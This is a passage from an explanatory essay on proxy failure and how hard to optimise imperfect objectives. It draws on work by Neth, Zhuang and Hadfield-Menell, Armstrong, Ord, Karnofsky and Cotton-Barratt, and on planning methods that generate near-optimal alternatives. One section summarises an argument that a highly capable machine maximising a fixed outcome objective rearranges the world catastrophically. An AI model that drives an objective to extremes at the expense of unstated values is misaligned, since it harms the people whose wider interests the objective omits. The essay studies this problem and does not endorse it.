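Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace such losses to trades that start out worthwhile and become steadily worse. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value gained from a small increase in that feature, divided by the added cost. In the happiness-only state, beauty's sensitivity is 19 times that of happiness. Moving a little of the budget back to beauty would therefore add 19 times as much value as it took away, but the optimiser doesn't do this because it wouldn't raise the proxy.

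Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way. It guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and in practice the bounds may be high. The example satisfies Compactness from any starting point, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty can't fall below zero.

He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true value is

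1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))),

which always lies between 0 and 1. This formula ranks all states in the same order as x + y, so maximising happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse. But every state is now worth more than 0, however little beauty it has. The set of affordable states worth at least 0 therefore extends for ever, and Compactness fails. A condition for proxy failure shouldn't depend on whether someone describes the same ranking with a bounded formula or an unbounded one.

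Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Given the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy optimum is not the best state. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A good deal gives something to at least one of the parties the proxy doesn't represent. The analogy is only suggestive, since in the linear example the best deal gives the unmentioned feature nothing. But the condition correctly holds in the exponential example and fails in the linear one.

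If Actual Balance holds, we get the more worrying result that full optimisation leaves the chooser worse off than doing nothing. With beauty at zero, the highest achievable value is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches the outcomes from those two starting points. The condition requires only that states can be ranked from better to worse, so someone who doubts that value can be expressed in numbers can still use it.

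Once we assume Actual Balance, little of the argument remains. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the condition holds, but a person can often judge this without writing down her true objective. Neth gives the example of an academic department that measures its research success by counting publications. Its members need only ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being as insignificant as possible. Alice could have asked whether any arrival time would make up for the greatest legal and physical risk Bob could find.

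### The cost of leaving something out

Neth defines two measures of the loss from optimising an incomplete objective. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest possible true value minus the true value of the proxy optimum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the present state minus the true value of the proxy optimum, so it is negative when the proxy optimum is better than the present state.

So paying to learn the true objective and then maximising it is better than maximising the proxy if learning it costs less than the ideal proxy loss. The next table applies this test to the example, assuming that learning the true objective costs 1, in the same units as true value.

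| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True value if she does nothing | 6 | 4 |
| True value if she maximises happiness alone | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| True value if she learns the true objective and maximises it, minus the cost | 5.64 | 5.64 |

At (2, 2) the test works, and she should be willing to pay up to 2.40. At (3, 3) it is incomplete, because it compares only two of her three choices. Paying 1 is better than maximising happiness, but doing nothing is better than both. Since the best state is only 0.64 better than the one she is in, she should pay at most 0.64. People who are already fairly well off therefore have less reason to pay for a better objective, as long as they are willing to do nothing.

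She would have to know the true objective already to calculate the ideal proxy loss exactly, so in practice she can use the test only with a rough guess at how much the missing features matter.

### Holding everything else fixed

The optimiser does harm in this model by taking resources from the unmentioned features. If it had to leave those features unchanged, any rise in the proxy would also be a rise in true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose this as one remedy, and it works well in Neth's example. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and holds beauty at 3 can raise happiness to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58. The total is then 6.58, only 0.06 below the best possible, even though she has maximised an objective that omits beauty. Starting from (2, 2), the same policy gives a total of 6.

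But Neth points out that it is hard to hold something fixed without being able to measure it. One of the NeurIPS referees also objected that holding features constant may not be desirable. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the system would have to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy is more practical for choices with a few obvious side effects, such as the cost and danger of Alice's journey.

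Another remedy is to change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a chooser can eventually reach the best state if she repeatedly picks the features with the highest and lowest sensitivities, optimises those and holds the rest constant. Neth and one of the referees object that she would have to know her true objective to pick those features. Neth would prefer her to stop when things start to get worse, which requires her to notice when that happens.

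### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not the path it takes. True value may rise for a long time before it falls, or fall from the first step, depending on which features the optimiser changes first. The theorem doesn't specify how fast either happens. The designers of the recommendation system can't use it to work out that they should stop when their proxy reaches 10, because that number came from an assumption about the path. Neth acknowledges that characterising short-run failure would need more assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

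The model also assumes that the optimiser controls everything, but competitors, laws and accidents may stop it from driving a feature to its minimum. Neth advises against relying on such limits, since outside changes could just as easily make a proxy less accurate.

Full control also matters because the proof works by taking a little from one feature and giving it to another, which requires slightly different options to choose from. A donor choosing from a list of 19 charities doesn't have such options, and comparing all 19 won't drive anything she cares about to its lowest possible value unless one of the charities already does so. Bob didn't have such options either until he began inventing plans.

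### Objectives that are nearly right

A stated objective can include every feature the chooser cares about and still give them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with each of these features but trade them off differently than the chooser would. They prove that for any state in which no feature can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads there. One of these states in Neth's example is (4.25, 0), so an objective can count beauty as good and still eliminate it.

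Ordinary mistakes about weights do much less damage in that example. The next table shows what happens when someone maximises happiness plus beauty but gives beauty too little weight.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty loses less than 3% of the true value. Each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, so even a small weight on beauty is enough to make the last units of happiness not worth pursuing. When the rate of exchange is constant, the same mistake can be serious. If the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the true value is x + 1.5y, the best state is (0, 5), worth 7.5. Someone who halves the weight on y maximises x + 0.75y and chooses (5, 0), worth 5.

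An objective can also be right about nearly every option and badly wrong about a few. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. If the stated objective has the first three values right but gives the crash a score of 1, anyone who maximises it will divert both trains and cause the crash.

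Twenty on/off switches have about a million possible settings. Suppose the objective is wrong about only one of them, a crash that it scores highest. A test of 10,000 random settings will miss the mistake 99% of the time. A controller who takes the best of 100 random settings will choose the crash about once in 10,000 attempts, while one who compares every setting will choose it every time.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this for a world with a continuous range of states and a true value between 0 and 1. A proxy passes their test if, at a randomly sampled state, the chance that it differs from true value by more than α is less than β. However small α and β are, some proxy passes the test but minimises true value when fully optimised. They construct one by slightly trimming the highest values of the true value function and adding a thin spike that reaches a score of 1 at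 the worst state. The spike can be thin enough for the proxy to pass, and because no other state scores as high, full optimisation selects the worst state.

The theorem depends on allowing the proxy a large error in some state. Let p be the state with the highest proxy score and b the state with the highest true value. If the proxy were within ε of true value in *every* state, p would be worth at most 2ε less than b, because p's true value is at least its proxy score minus ε, and that score is at least b's proxy score, which is at least b's true value minus ε. Someone who plans to search very hard therefore needs to know the largest error in the objective, not just the typical one.

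Cross and colleagues describe the proxy they construct as "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. They prove only that a catastrophic proxy exists, not that anyone is likely to choose it. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how the people or machines that produce the objective tend to go wrong. The missing-features result is more troubling in this respect because, where its assumptions hold, optimising any objective that omits a feature drives that feature to its minimum.

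In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable machine usually causes disaster when it maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They compare two robots that have no information about what people want. One has an untrained network and moves more or less at random, so it falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary function of its camera input, so it rearranges the world to increase that function's value. Under their conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about her preferences to avoid catastrophe with a highly capable machine. They also show that a machine whose capability is limited by the right amount does valuable work with the same imperfect objective.

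The argument applies when pursuing an arbitrary goal as far as possible is much worse than acting at random. Such a result is plausible for a machine that can rearrange the world, but much less so for an assistant choosing between trains.

### A dilemma for decision theory

According to decision theory, people should maximise utility, and Neth asks which utility function they should use. A broad one, which covers everything they care about, is usually too complicated to write down. They can write down a narrow one, such as money, but maximising it leads to proxy failure. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and the metrics used in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

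A decision theorist could reply that nobody has to write down a utility function. If someone's preferences follow certain rules, such as preferring a to c whenever she prefers a to b and b to c, then she is maximising some utility function, even if she doesn't know what it is. Neth answers that this is very little guidance, because perfectly consistent preferences can still be terrible. Consistency also doesn't help someone who has to give an objective to somebody else, as Alice did.

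The dilemma is real for anyone who intends to maximise one fixed formula. It is less of a problem for an official who uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridge designs, because she can check both for anything the analysis left out.

A utility function can also fall between broad and narrow. In the example with happiness and beauty, someone who gives beauty half its proper weight avoids 93% of the ideal proxy loss, and even a tenth of the proper weight avoids a third of it. To do this, she has to think of including beauty and have some measure of it, though the measure needn't be precise.

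## How well must the objective be understood before it is pushed hard?

The chooser who halved the weight on beauty lost little, but she had at least included it. Before searching hard, people need a way to check whether they have left out anything important. Telling them to understand the objective isn't enough, because they may wrongly believe they already do, as Bob did with Alice's.

### A chess final and "do the most good"

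The player in Cotton-Barratt's chess final can check that her purpose is clear. She can tell whether any ending counts as a win, even one that nobody has seen before. The rules cover every move, so she can't win by moving a bishop like a knight. Winning also takes away nothing she cares about, since a sacrificed queen doesn't matter once the game is over. So if a long search finds a bizarre move that wins, she should play it.

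She needs the rules as well as the goal. "Win the game" doesn't exclude bribing her opponent, just as "as fast as possible" didn't exclude the parachute. Most objectives outside games come without a rule book. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) point out that although optimisation has been very successful in mathematics, it isn't obvious that the same processes suit complex and open social systems.

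"Do the most good", a common summary of effective altruism, fails all of these checks. Two people who accept it may disagree about whether a happier but less free world is better. It doesn't specify which means are allowed, and someone who pursues it may sacrifice friendships or honesty, which could be part of the good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argues that maximising something means being ready to give up everything else for it, which is dangerous unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. He thinks nobody is that sure about the good, because people can't define it precisely or measure it reliably.

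In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord borrowed Karnofsky's phrase "maximization is perilous" and explained why the danger is greatest in the last stages of optimisation. Someone who takes up running gets fitter and happier as her times improve. If she goes on until she will sacrifice anything for a faster time, she may lose her relationships and her career for a few seconds. The steps she leaves until last improve her times least for what she gives up, and some badly damage things she wasn't tracking.

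Ord also compares options that save one, 99 and 100 lives. Going from one to 99 matters far more than going from 99 to 100, so someone who doubts that lives saved are all that matters can stop at 99 and lose very little. This works when returns flatten towards the top, as Ord assumes. But when a few options are far better than the rest, as in some data on charities, stopping just short of the best can lose much more than 1% of the benefit.

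### Would a correct maximiser avoid the pitfalls?

A defender of maximising can reply that these are all examples of doing it badly. If lying for a good cause does more harm than good, a person who really maximises the good won't lie.

Ord makes a similar point about utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness they produce. In his view, people needn't use that standard to choose their acts. Someone who asks every morning which cereal would make her happiest, and whether chewing more slowly would help, will probably be less happy than someone who just eats breakfast. She may also reason in her own favour, for example by deciding that a friend's possession would create more happiness if she had it, and then taking it. A utilitarian who expects such mistakes should make decisions in whatever way leads to the most happiness, even if that means not thinking about happiness at all.

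Karnofsky answers that spreading a goal can harm it, because the people who take up the slogan are not perfect and some of them will do damage. So even though a perfect maximiser would avoid the pitfalls, "maximise this" is not safe advice.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 made Karnofsky more worried about the pitfalls of maximising, and he said that if he rewrote his argument, he would be less reassuring about how well effective altruists avoid them. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. But the case doesn't clearly show that maximising was to blame. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know Bankman-Fried's motives, and that pride, shame and plain error could explain a lot. The causes Bankman-Fried wanted to fund already had plenty of money, so each extra dollar was worth less to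 them, and a careful maximiser would have been cautious about risking what they had. Ord thinks Bankman-Fried's bets had negative expected value even by Bankman-Fried's own standard.

One commenter objected to Karnofsky that most people are more tempted to be too moderate. The surveys of beliefs about charities support this, since most people think the best charity is only slightly better than an average one. A warning against maximising gives them another reason not to look for the best. But Karnofsky is mainly worried about a small minority who could do a lot of harm. Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that general advice reaches such people. In his experience, those who welcome appeals to integrity were already inclined to act with integrity.

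Karnofsky checks an objective by comparing what it recommends with his moral judgment about particular cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked him how he would answer a strict utilitarian who told him to put all of a foundation's money into the single best cause. He replied that even the most systematic ethical theories rely on an inner voice to judge their thought experiments, so that voice must also count when it objects to their conclusions. A commenter complained that this approach depends on parochial intuitions, when the number of people who could live in the future is large enough to outweigh many other concerns. That is a reason not to let intuition decide everything, but someone who ignores it completely loses what may be her only warning that her objective has left something out.

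### Going all out for the likelier objective

Sometimes a person can narrow her doubts about the objective to a few candidates. Ord gives the example of killing a million people to save a million and one. Utilitarianism might count this as a gain of one life, while every other moral theory would call it terrible. The simplest policy would be to follow the theory she finds most likely. Ord says that most people who have thought about the problem reject this policy.

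In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a case in which the simple policy is best. Each turn, a robot can stay where it is or move one square along a row of three. One candidate objective gives it 1 point for each turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and has no way to learn more. The objectives are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that whenever one gives a reward, the other gives nothing.

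Suppose the robot starts on the left and has 100 turns. The table shows its expected reward both when every turn on a square is worth the same and when each further turn there is worth less.

| Plan | Turns on left | Turns on right | Expected reward, constant returns | Expected reward, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 100 | 0 | 50.1 | 12.1 |
| Cross to the right halfway through | 50 | 49 | 49.5 | 14.5 |
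| Keep going back and forth | 25 | 25 | 25.0 | 9.2 |

With constant returns, the robot should stay on the left and ignore an objective that is almost as likely to be correct. Armstrong argues that even someone who cares only about the right-hand square would accept this policy if she had to choose before knowing which objective was likelier. Pursuing only the likelier objective gives her everything or nothing, with an average of about 50, while going back and forth gives her 25. She has reason to object only after learning that her objective is the less likely one.

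The argument is correct, but the benefit of intensive optimisation is small here. Armstrong compares it with going back and forth, which wastes half the turns on the centre square. Crossing once loses only about 1% of the expected reward and guarantees at least 49 points whichever objective is right.

### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong concludes that a chooser who isn't sure of the objective need not be too afraid of optimising hard if four conditions hold:

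1. She maximises a mix of the candidate objectives, with each weighted by its probability, instead of only the likeliest.
2. The true objective is one of the candidates, and nothing pushes its probability down unfairly.
3. All the candidates are on a common scale.
4. If the true objective has diminishing returns, the mix takes them into account.

The weighted mix matters when the objectives are not mutually exclusive. Suppose the robot can also reach a square that gives 0.7 by the left objective and 0.5 by the right. Its expected reward there is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60 a turn, compared with 0.50 on the left square. A robot that considered only the more likely objective would stay on the left square and miss the compromise.

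Armstrong thinks including the true objective in the mix is the hardest condition to meet. People and machines tend to favour simple explanations, and what someone really wants is usually complicated. "As fast as possible" is much simpler than everything Alice cares about, so Bob would probably give it too much weight even if he had considered both. If nobody has thought of the true objective, it gets no weight, and the mix doesn't protect against driving an unmentioned feature to its minimum.

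Without a common scale, an objective with a 1% chance of being right and scores that run up to 100 has as much influence as one that is certain to be right and has scores that run up to 1. In a long list of candidates, some will be easy to score very highly on, and a maximiser will put most of its effort into those. Armstrong recommends rescaling all the objectives, although he says every standard method introduces small distortions.

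The answer in Ord's example can depend on the scale used to compare the two theories. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism expects to gain 0.9 of a life by killing the million. She should refuse if the act is more than nine times as bad under the other theory as one death is under utilitarianism, because a 10% chance of that outweighs the expected gain. Killing a million people will be far worse than that on almost any reasonable scale, so she doesn't need to settle which theory is true.

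### How diminishing returns reverse the verdict

In the last column of the table, the robot does better by crossing to the right than by staying on the left. The figures use the formula that Armstrong suggests. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth

1/(log n + 1).

If the first turn counts as 1, the third is worth 0.59 and the hundredth about 0.18. After 50 turns on the left, the robot gains more from a new square, even though the right-hand objective is slightly less likely. Crossing halfway through now beats staying by about 20%.

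Armstrong thinks that most human values behave like this, and that this explains much of the fear of optimising hard. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Someone might happily trade a little fun for a little friendship, but she would probably regret making the same trade a million times.

He also states, without proof, a more general result for a robot that has a small chance of being stopped at each turn. The best plan visits both squares infinitely often, however likely one objective is, as long as the other has some chance of being right. But if the left objective has a probability of 90%, the robot spends about 3,000 turns on the left before one turn on the right is worth as much as another on the left. At 99%, the number of turns has 43 digits, so in practice the robot will never cross. Returns have to diminish faster than this to protect an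 objective that the chooser thinks is unlikely.

One commenter pointed out that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to work out, and that getting it wrong can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the chooser averages over several possible shapes, the ones that diminish most slowly may dominate. Armstrong proposed rescaling those too.

### How accurate the weights must be

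In the original case with constant returns, a tiny error in the probabilities can determine where the robot stays. If the probabilities were 49.9% and 50.1% instead, the robot would go to the right square and stay there, so the left objective would fall from 1 a turn to 0.

Now suppose there are two compromise squares, one worth 0.7 to the left objective and 0.5 to the right, and the other the reverse. The same mistake sends the robot to the wrong compromise, but the score on the left objective falls only from 0.7 to 0.5. So a chooser needs to know the weights much less precisely when some options score fairly well on every candidate objective. She can look for such options without knowing which objective is right.

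Conflict between objectives makes mistakes worse. In another of Armstrong's examples, each objective has a favourite square that gives it 1.5 a turn and takes 0.1 from the other. The robot then harms one objective to serve the other, although the case for each was almost equally strong. Armstrong cites the conflict between keeping people happy and *negative utilitarianism*, the view that what matters is reducing suffering. He thinks such conflicts are more dangerous than ordinary competition for resources.

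The robot also had no way to learn which objective was right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the result depends heavily on this assumption, and that when the chooser can learn, optimising the most likely objective or the mix is almost always worse than learning. Armstrong agreed. With constant returns, the robot can expect about 50 points if it stays ignorant, and nearly 100 if someone tells it at the start which objective is right. It should therefore be willing to spend almost half its turns finding out.

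### How long to spend on reflection

People can usually understand a purpose a little better by thinking about it for longer or asking someone, but this leaves less time to act. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is often worth spending between 3% and 30% of an activity's time reflecting on its purpose. As a rough illustration, he supposes that each doubling of reflection time makes the results 10% better, and says the best share would then be about 12%. He gives only the result of what he calls a "scribbled calculation", but the steps are short.

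Let s be the share of time that goes on reflection. The rest, 1 − s, goes on doing the work, and the amount of work is proportional to it. If doubling s always makes the work 1.1 times as good, its quality is proportional to s^k, where 2^k = 1.1. This gives

k = log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.138.

The total result is the amount of work times its quality:

V = (1 − s) × s^k.

It is easiest to maximise the logarithm, log(1 − s) + k log s. Its slope is zero when

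k/s = 1/(1 − s), so s = k/(1 + k) ≈ 0.12.

At this point, moving one more minute from work to reflection improves the quality by the same percentage that it reduces the amount of work.

| Improvement from each doubling | k | Best share for reflection | Loss from spending only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.070 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.138 | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.379 | 27% | 61% |

Cotton-Barratt's range of 3% to 30% of time for reflection corresponds to improvements of about 2% to 35% from each doubling of that time. A person doesn't need to know the improvement very accurately. If it is 10%, the best share is about 12%, but anyone who spends between 3% and 30% of her time on reflection gets at least 90% of the best result. The big losses come from hardly reflecting at all on a purpose that would benefit from it. If Bob had an hour to plan Alice's journey, 12% would be about seven minutes,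 which is plenty of time to ask her about money and risk.

The formula still overrates rushing, because more work always increases the total, however poor the quality. It therefore can't describe Bob, whose extra searching made the plan worse. When a misunderstood objective can do harm, reflection is more valuable than the table suggests, especially before the search begins. Cotton-Barratt recommends reflecting first where possible, but he expects people to go on acting with an imperfect understanding, so he also recommends optimising less hard.

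The calculation also assumes that the chooser can find any misunderstanding of the objective by thinking, but some show up only when other people react to what the chooser is doing.

### When other people are part of the objective

In the chess final, the opponent does everything she can to stop the player winning, but she can't change what counts as a win. Other objectives depend on people who can change what the score means, or who stop cooperating when they notice someone trying to steer them.

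Cotton-Barratt warns about goals such as getting someone to say yes, persuading them of a particular fact, or seeming impressive. People dislike being treated as a means to an end, and he thinks they are often good at sensing it, even from little evidence. The test is whether the other person is a willing collaborator in the goal. He has no such worry about trying to give the clearest explanation or make someone feel comfortable, because the other person would be glad of the help.

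He gives two reasons why it is often sensible to treat someone who is steering you as an adversary. One is that such people choose what to reveal. Suppose two students each take 12 subjects. A friend learns by chance that one got a B+ in chemistry, and hears the other boast about an A− in history. The student with the B+ may well be stronger overall, because the other probably picked his best grade. If his grades follow a bell curve around his average, with a standard deviation of one step (such as from B+ to A−), the best of 12 will be about 1.6 steps above that average. An A− then suggests that he averages between a B and a B+. The optimiser's curse requires the same correction.

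The other reason is that only correcting for the boasting could still leave an incentive to boast, because the boaster knows more about his grades than his listeners do. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks listeners should add a small further penalty, and make it somewhat larger to cover the attempts they fail to notice. Someone who optimises a conversation for agreement may end up less trusted than if she had not tried.

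People don't always react this way. A commenter who had studied lobbying in Washington replied that officials find lobbyists' research useful even though they know it is biased. But officials expect the bias and can compare several lobbyists, whereas a friend who discovers that a conversation was a sales pitch had no warning.

Ord thinks maximising happiness has drawbacks even for someone who is certain that happiness is all that matters. If she works with people who also value other things, sacrificing those things for the last bit of happiness is uncooperative, and she loses the chance to make deals with them. He imagines two friends who each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a political issue, so that their gifts would roughly cancel out. If they talked first, they could give the $2,000 to a charity they both like. Ord admits that such deals require trust, because each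 friend has to believe that the other would really have given the money to the opposing side.

When an organisation rewards people for a measure, those people do the optimising. Ord describes how a target for hospital waiting times can work well at first, until hospitals start sacrificing quality of care to get patients through faster. Managers at the US bank Wells Fargo set sales targets for accounts and other products. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million because employees had secretly opened accounts to meet these targets and earn bonuses. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised.

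An account normally indicates that a customer wants to do business with the bank, but that stopped being true once employees could earn a bonus by opening accounts without asking customers. The managers could have studied years of earlier sales without seeing the problem, because employees under less pressure had less reason to fake customers' consent.

A prize for winning works well enough in chess, where an arbiter watches the board and both players know what counts as cheating. *Beware the Variable-Maximizers* therefore goes too far when it uses the bank's case to argue that no single reward can produce the right behaviour. The bank rewarded a number that its employees could raise on their own, and it checked too rarely whether customers had agreed. Before pushing a measure hard, a manager can ask the people who will be judged by it how they would raise it if they didn't care about doing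 the job well. If they can think of an easy way, the objective isn't ready.

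## Can a hard search be used only to find candidates?

Someone who doesn't trust her objective enough to maximise it can still search hard on it, as long as she doesn't commit to the top-scoring option. She uses the score to find a shortlist of good and varied options, then chooses among them with a second judgement that includes what the score leaves out.

Bob would be doing a version of this if he chose by feel from a set of pretty good plans. Cotton-Barratt says that whether this beats booking the first pretty good plan depends on how much of Bob's unstated knowledge is in his gut reactions to plans and how much is in the way he searches. If he winces at the thought of a parachute, he can search widely. If his knowledge is only a habit of thinking of taxis and trains first, he has no useful feelings about helicopters, so he should stop early or let Alice choose.

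### What a second judgement is worth

Suppose someone is choosing among 100 options, and the options' true values and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If she knew the true values, she would get 2.51 on average, but if she picks the option with the highest score, she gets 1.77 on average.

Now suppose she gets a second score, just as noisy as the first, and averages the two. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. The error in the average then has variance

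v = (1 + ρ)/2.

The averaged scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so the highest of the 100 is about 2.51 × √(1 + v). By the shrinkage formula, the option behind it is worth 1/(1 + v) of that on average, which comes to

2.51/√(1 + v).

| What she chooses by | v | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 1.77 |
| Two scores with identical errors | 1 | 1.77 |
| Two scores, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.90 |
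| Two scores with independent errors | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 2.51 |

The second score is useful only if its errors fall on different options from the first score's. If the two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score loses more than half its benefit.

A careful second judgement of 100 options may take too long, so suppose she makes it only for those with the best first scores. The next table assumes independent errors.

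| Options she judges a second time | She picks by the second score alone | She picks by the average of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.05 |

Judging the ten shortlisted options gets her nearly all the benefit of judging all 100, because an option with a poor first score would need an exceptional second one to win. She does better if she takes the first score into account in the final choice. But the shortlist helps even if she ignores that score, since every option on it has already passed one test.

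Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, find a similar pattern in a model where an algorithm shows a person some of the options and the aim is to pick the best of them all. They prove that if the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and rank the options independently, showing the person two options is more likely to succeed than letting either choose alone. They also prove that, with three options, a more accurate partner can sometimes gain from working with a less accurate one.

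In the main model, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor below one for each pair of options in the wrong order. With three options and a factor of one half, the person or the algorithm alone picks the best option 57% of the time. If the algorithm shows its top two and the person chooses between them, the person picks the best option 60% of the time. The person sometimes rejects the best option when the algorithm ranked it first, but more often chooses it when the algorithm ranked it second.

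### Searching for options that differ

The ten highest scorers may be ten versions of the same plan, which would leave the judge without a real choice. Operations researchers, who use mathematical models to plan things like water supply and land use, have a method for avoiding this, which Brill, Chang and Hopkins described in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). They were writing about public planning, where a model always misses some important issues because they are qualitative or unknown, or because officials haven't revealed them. They noticed that many plans score almost equally well on the issues in the model but involve very different decisions. Some of these plans may be much better than others on the issues the model misses.

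Their procedure is called Hop, Skip and Jump. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, set out the steps for a problem where the stated objective is low cost:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much extra cost is acceptable, such as 10%, and allow any plan within that limit.
3. Among those plans, find the one that makes the least use of whatever the cheapest plan uses.
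4. Repeat, each time avoiding whatever any earlier plan used, until there are enough plans or no new ones appear.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of water a day. A unit costs £10 from the river, £12 from wells and £15 from a desalination plant. The cheapest plan uses only river water and costs £1,000. With a 10% margin, the town can spend another £100. The second plan uses as little river water as possible. Replacing a unit of river water with well water adds £2, so the plan takes 50 units from each. The third plan uses as much desalinated water as possible. Each unit adds £5, so the plan takes 20 units from the desalination plant and 80 from the river. The model doesn't account for drought, but a council that worries about drought can use these plans to see what an extra £100 a day would buy.

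Accepting slightly less of the stated objective can allow much more of what the objective omits. In Neth's example, someone who maximised happiness alone ended up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If she accepts 10% less happiness, she can have 3.82 units of happiness and up to 2.55 of beauty. That makes a total of up to 6.37, compared with a best possible total of 6.64. She doesn't need to measure beauty, but she has to recognise it when she compares the plans.

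A planner might instead list several objectives and discard a plan only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Chang and colleagues point out that if the list is incomplete, the best plan overall may look inferior on every listed objective and be discarded.

Energy planners now use the approach widely. Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, studied how Belgium could import hydrogen from Morocco, either as hydrogen or in the form of ammonia, methane or methanol. For each of the four, they found the cheapest design and then mapped the designs that cost up to 10% more. These are the ranges they found for transport by ship:

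| Shipped as | Wind (GW) | Solar (GW) | Hydrogen storage (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 |
| Ammonia | 0–20 | 0–35 | 0–100 |
| Methane | 0–20 | 0–40 | 0–100 |
| Methanol | 0–10 | 12–40 | 16–162 |

The project to ship hydrogen could do without wind farms if local people objected, or without solar, and stay within the margin. A planner who saw only the cheapest design might think that wind was essential. But planners can't choose each component independently, because a design without wind needs more solar panels, more storage and larger electrolysers (the machines that make hydrogen from water).

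Kchaou and colleagues left the judging to others, but Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, both generated and judged designs for the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They interviewed managers, staff, students and others about what mattered to them, and derived 11 measures, including running costs, land use and the number of lorries on campus. They then generated 691 designs that cost up to 30% more than the cheapest, and ranked them according to the preferences of 11 of the people involved.

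The cheapest design ranked between 50th and 200th for each person, and was in the top tenth for only three. No design was in everyone's top tenth, but every design in anyone's top tenth made full use of a deep geothermal plant and of waste heat from the data centre, so the exercise did show where people agreed.

Bergup and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's interview answers and used it to rank the 691 designs, rather than having anyone look through them. The second judgement was therefore also a stated objective, though a much fuller one. The ranks also exaggerate the differences between designs, since several scored about equally well for each person.

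### How far below the top to look

A narrow margin can leave out all the sensible options. Of Bob's plans with a travel time, the fastest takes just under 55 minutes, so a 10% margin would allow anything up to about 60 minutes. Three plans qualify, and each involves either a speeding driver or a helicopter on a stranger's land. The helicopter from a proper helipad takes 65 minutes, so it is excluded, and the taxi would need a margin of more than 60%. Bob could widen the margin, but it is simpler to put the usual options on every shortlist, whatever they score.

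A very wide margin has the opposite problem, because the judge may lose sight of what the score was measuring. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people in Longyearbyen, an isolated Arctic town on Svalbard, to design its energy supply. The researchers had calculated 56,050 workable designs in advance. Residents moved sliders for wind, solar, imported fuels, heat storage and hydrogen, and saw the effect on prices, emissions and the risk of failure. The tool allowed designs that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest.

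On average, residents chose designs that cost 81% more. When Vågerö and colleagues asked how much extra they would accept, the average answer was 26%. Nearly half had named the price of electricity as a priority. The researchers wonder how well residents understood the extra cost, and who they thought would pay it. The two figures are far apart, though a resident might reasonably pay 81% more for a cleaner and safer supply. Limiting the extra cost to around 26% would have kept the designs within what residents said they could accept.

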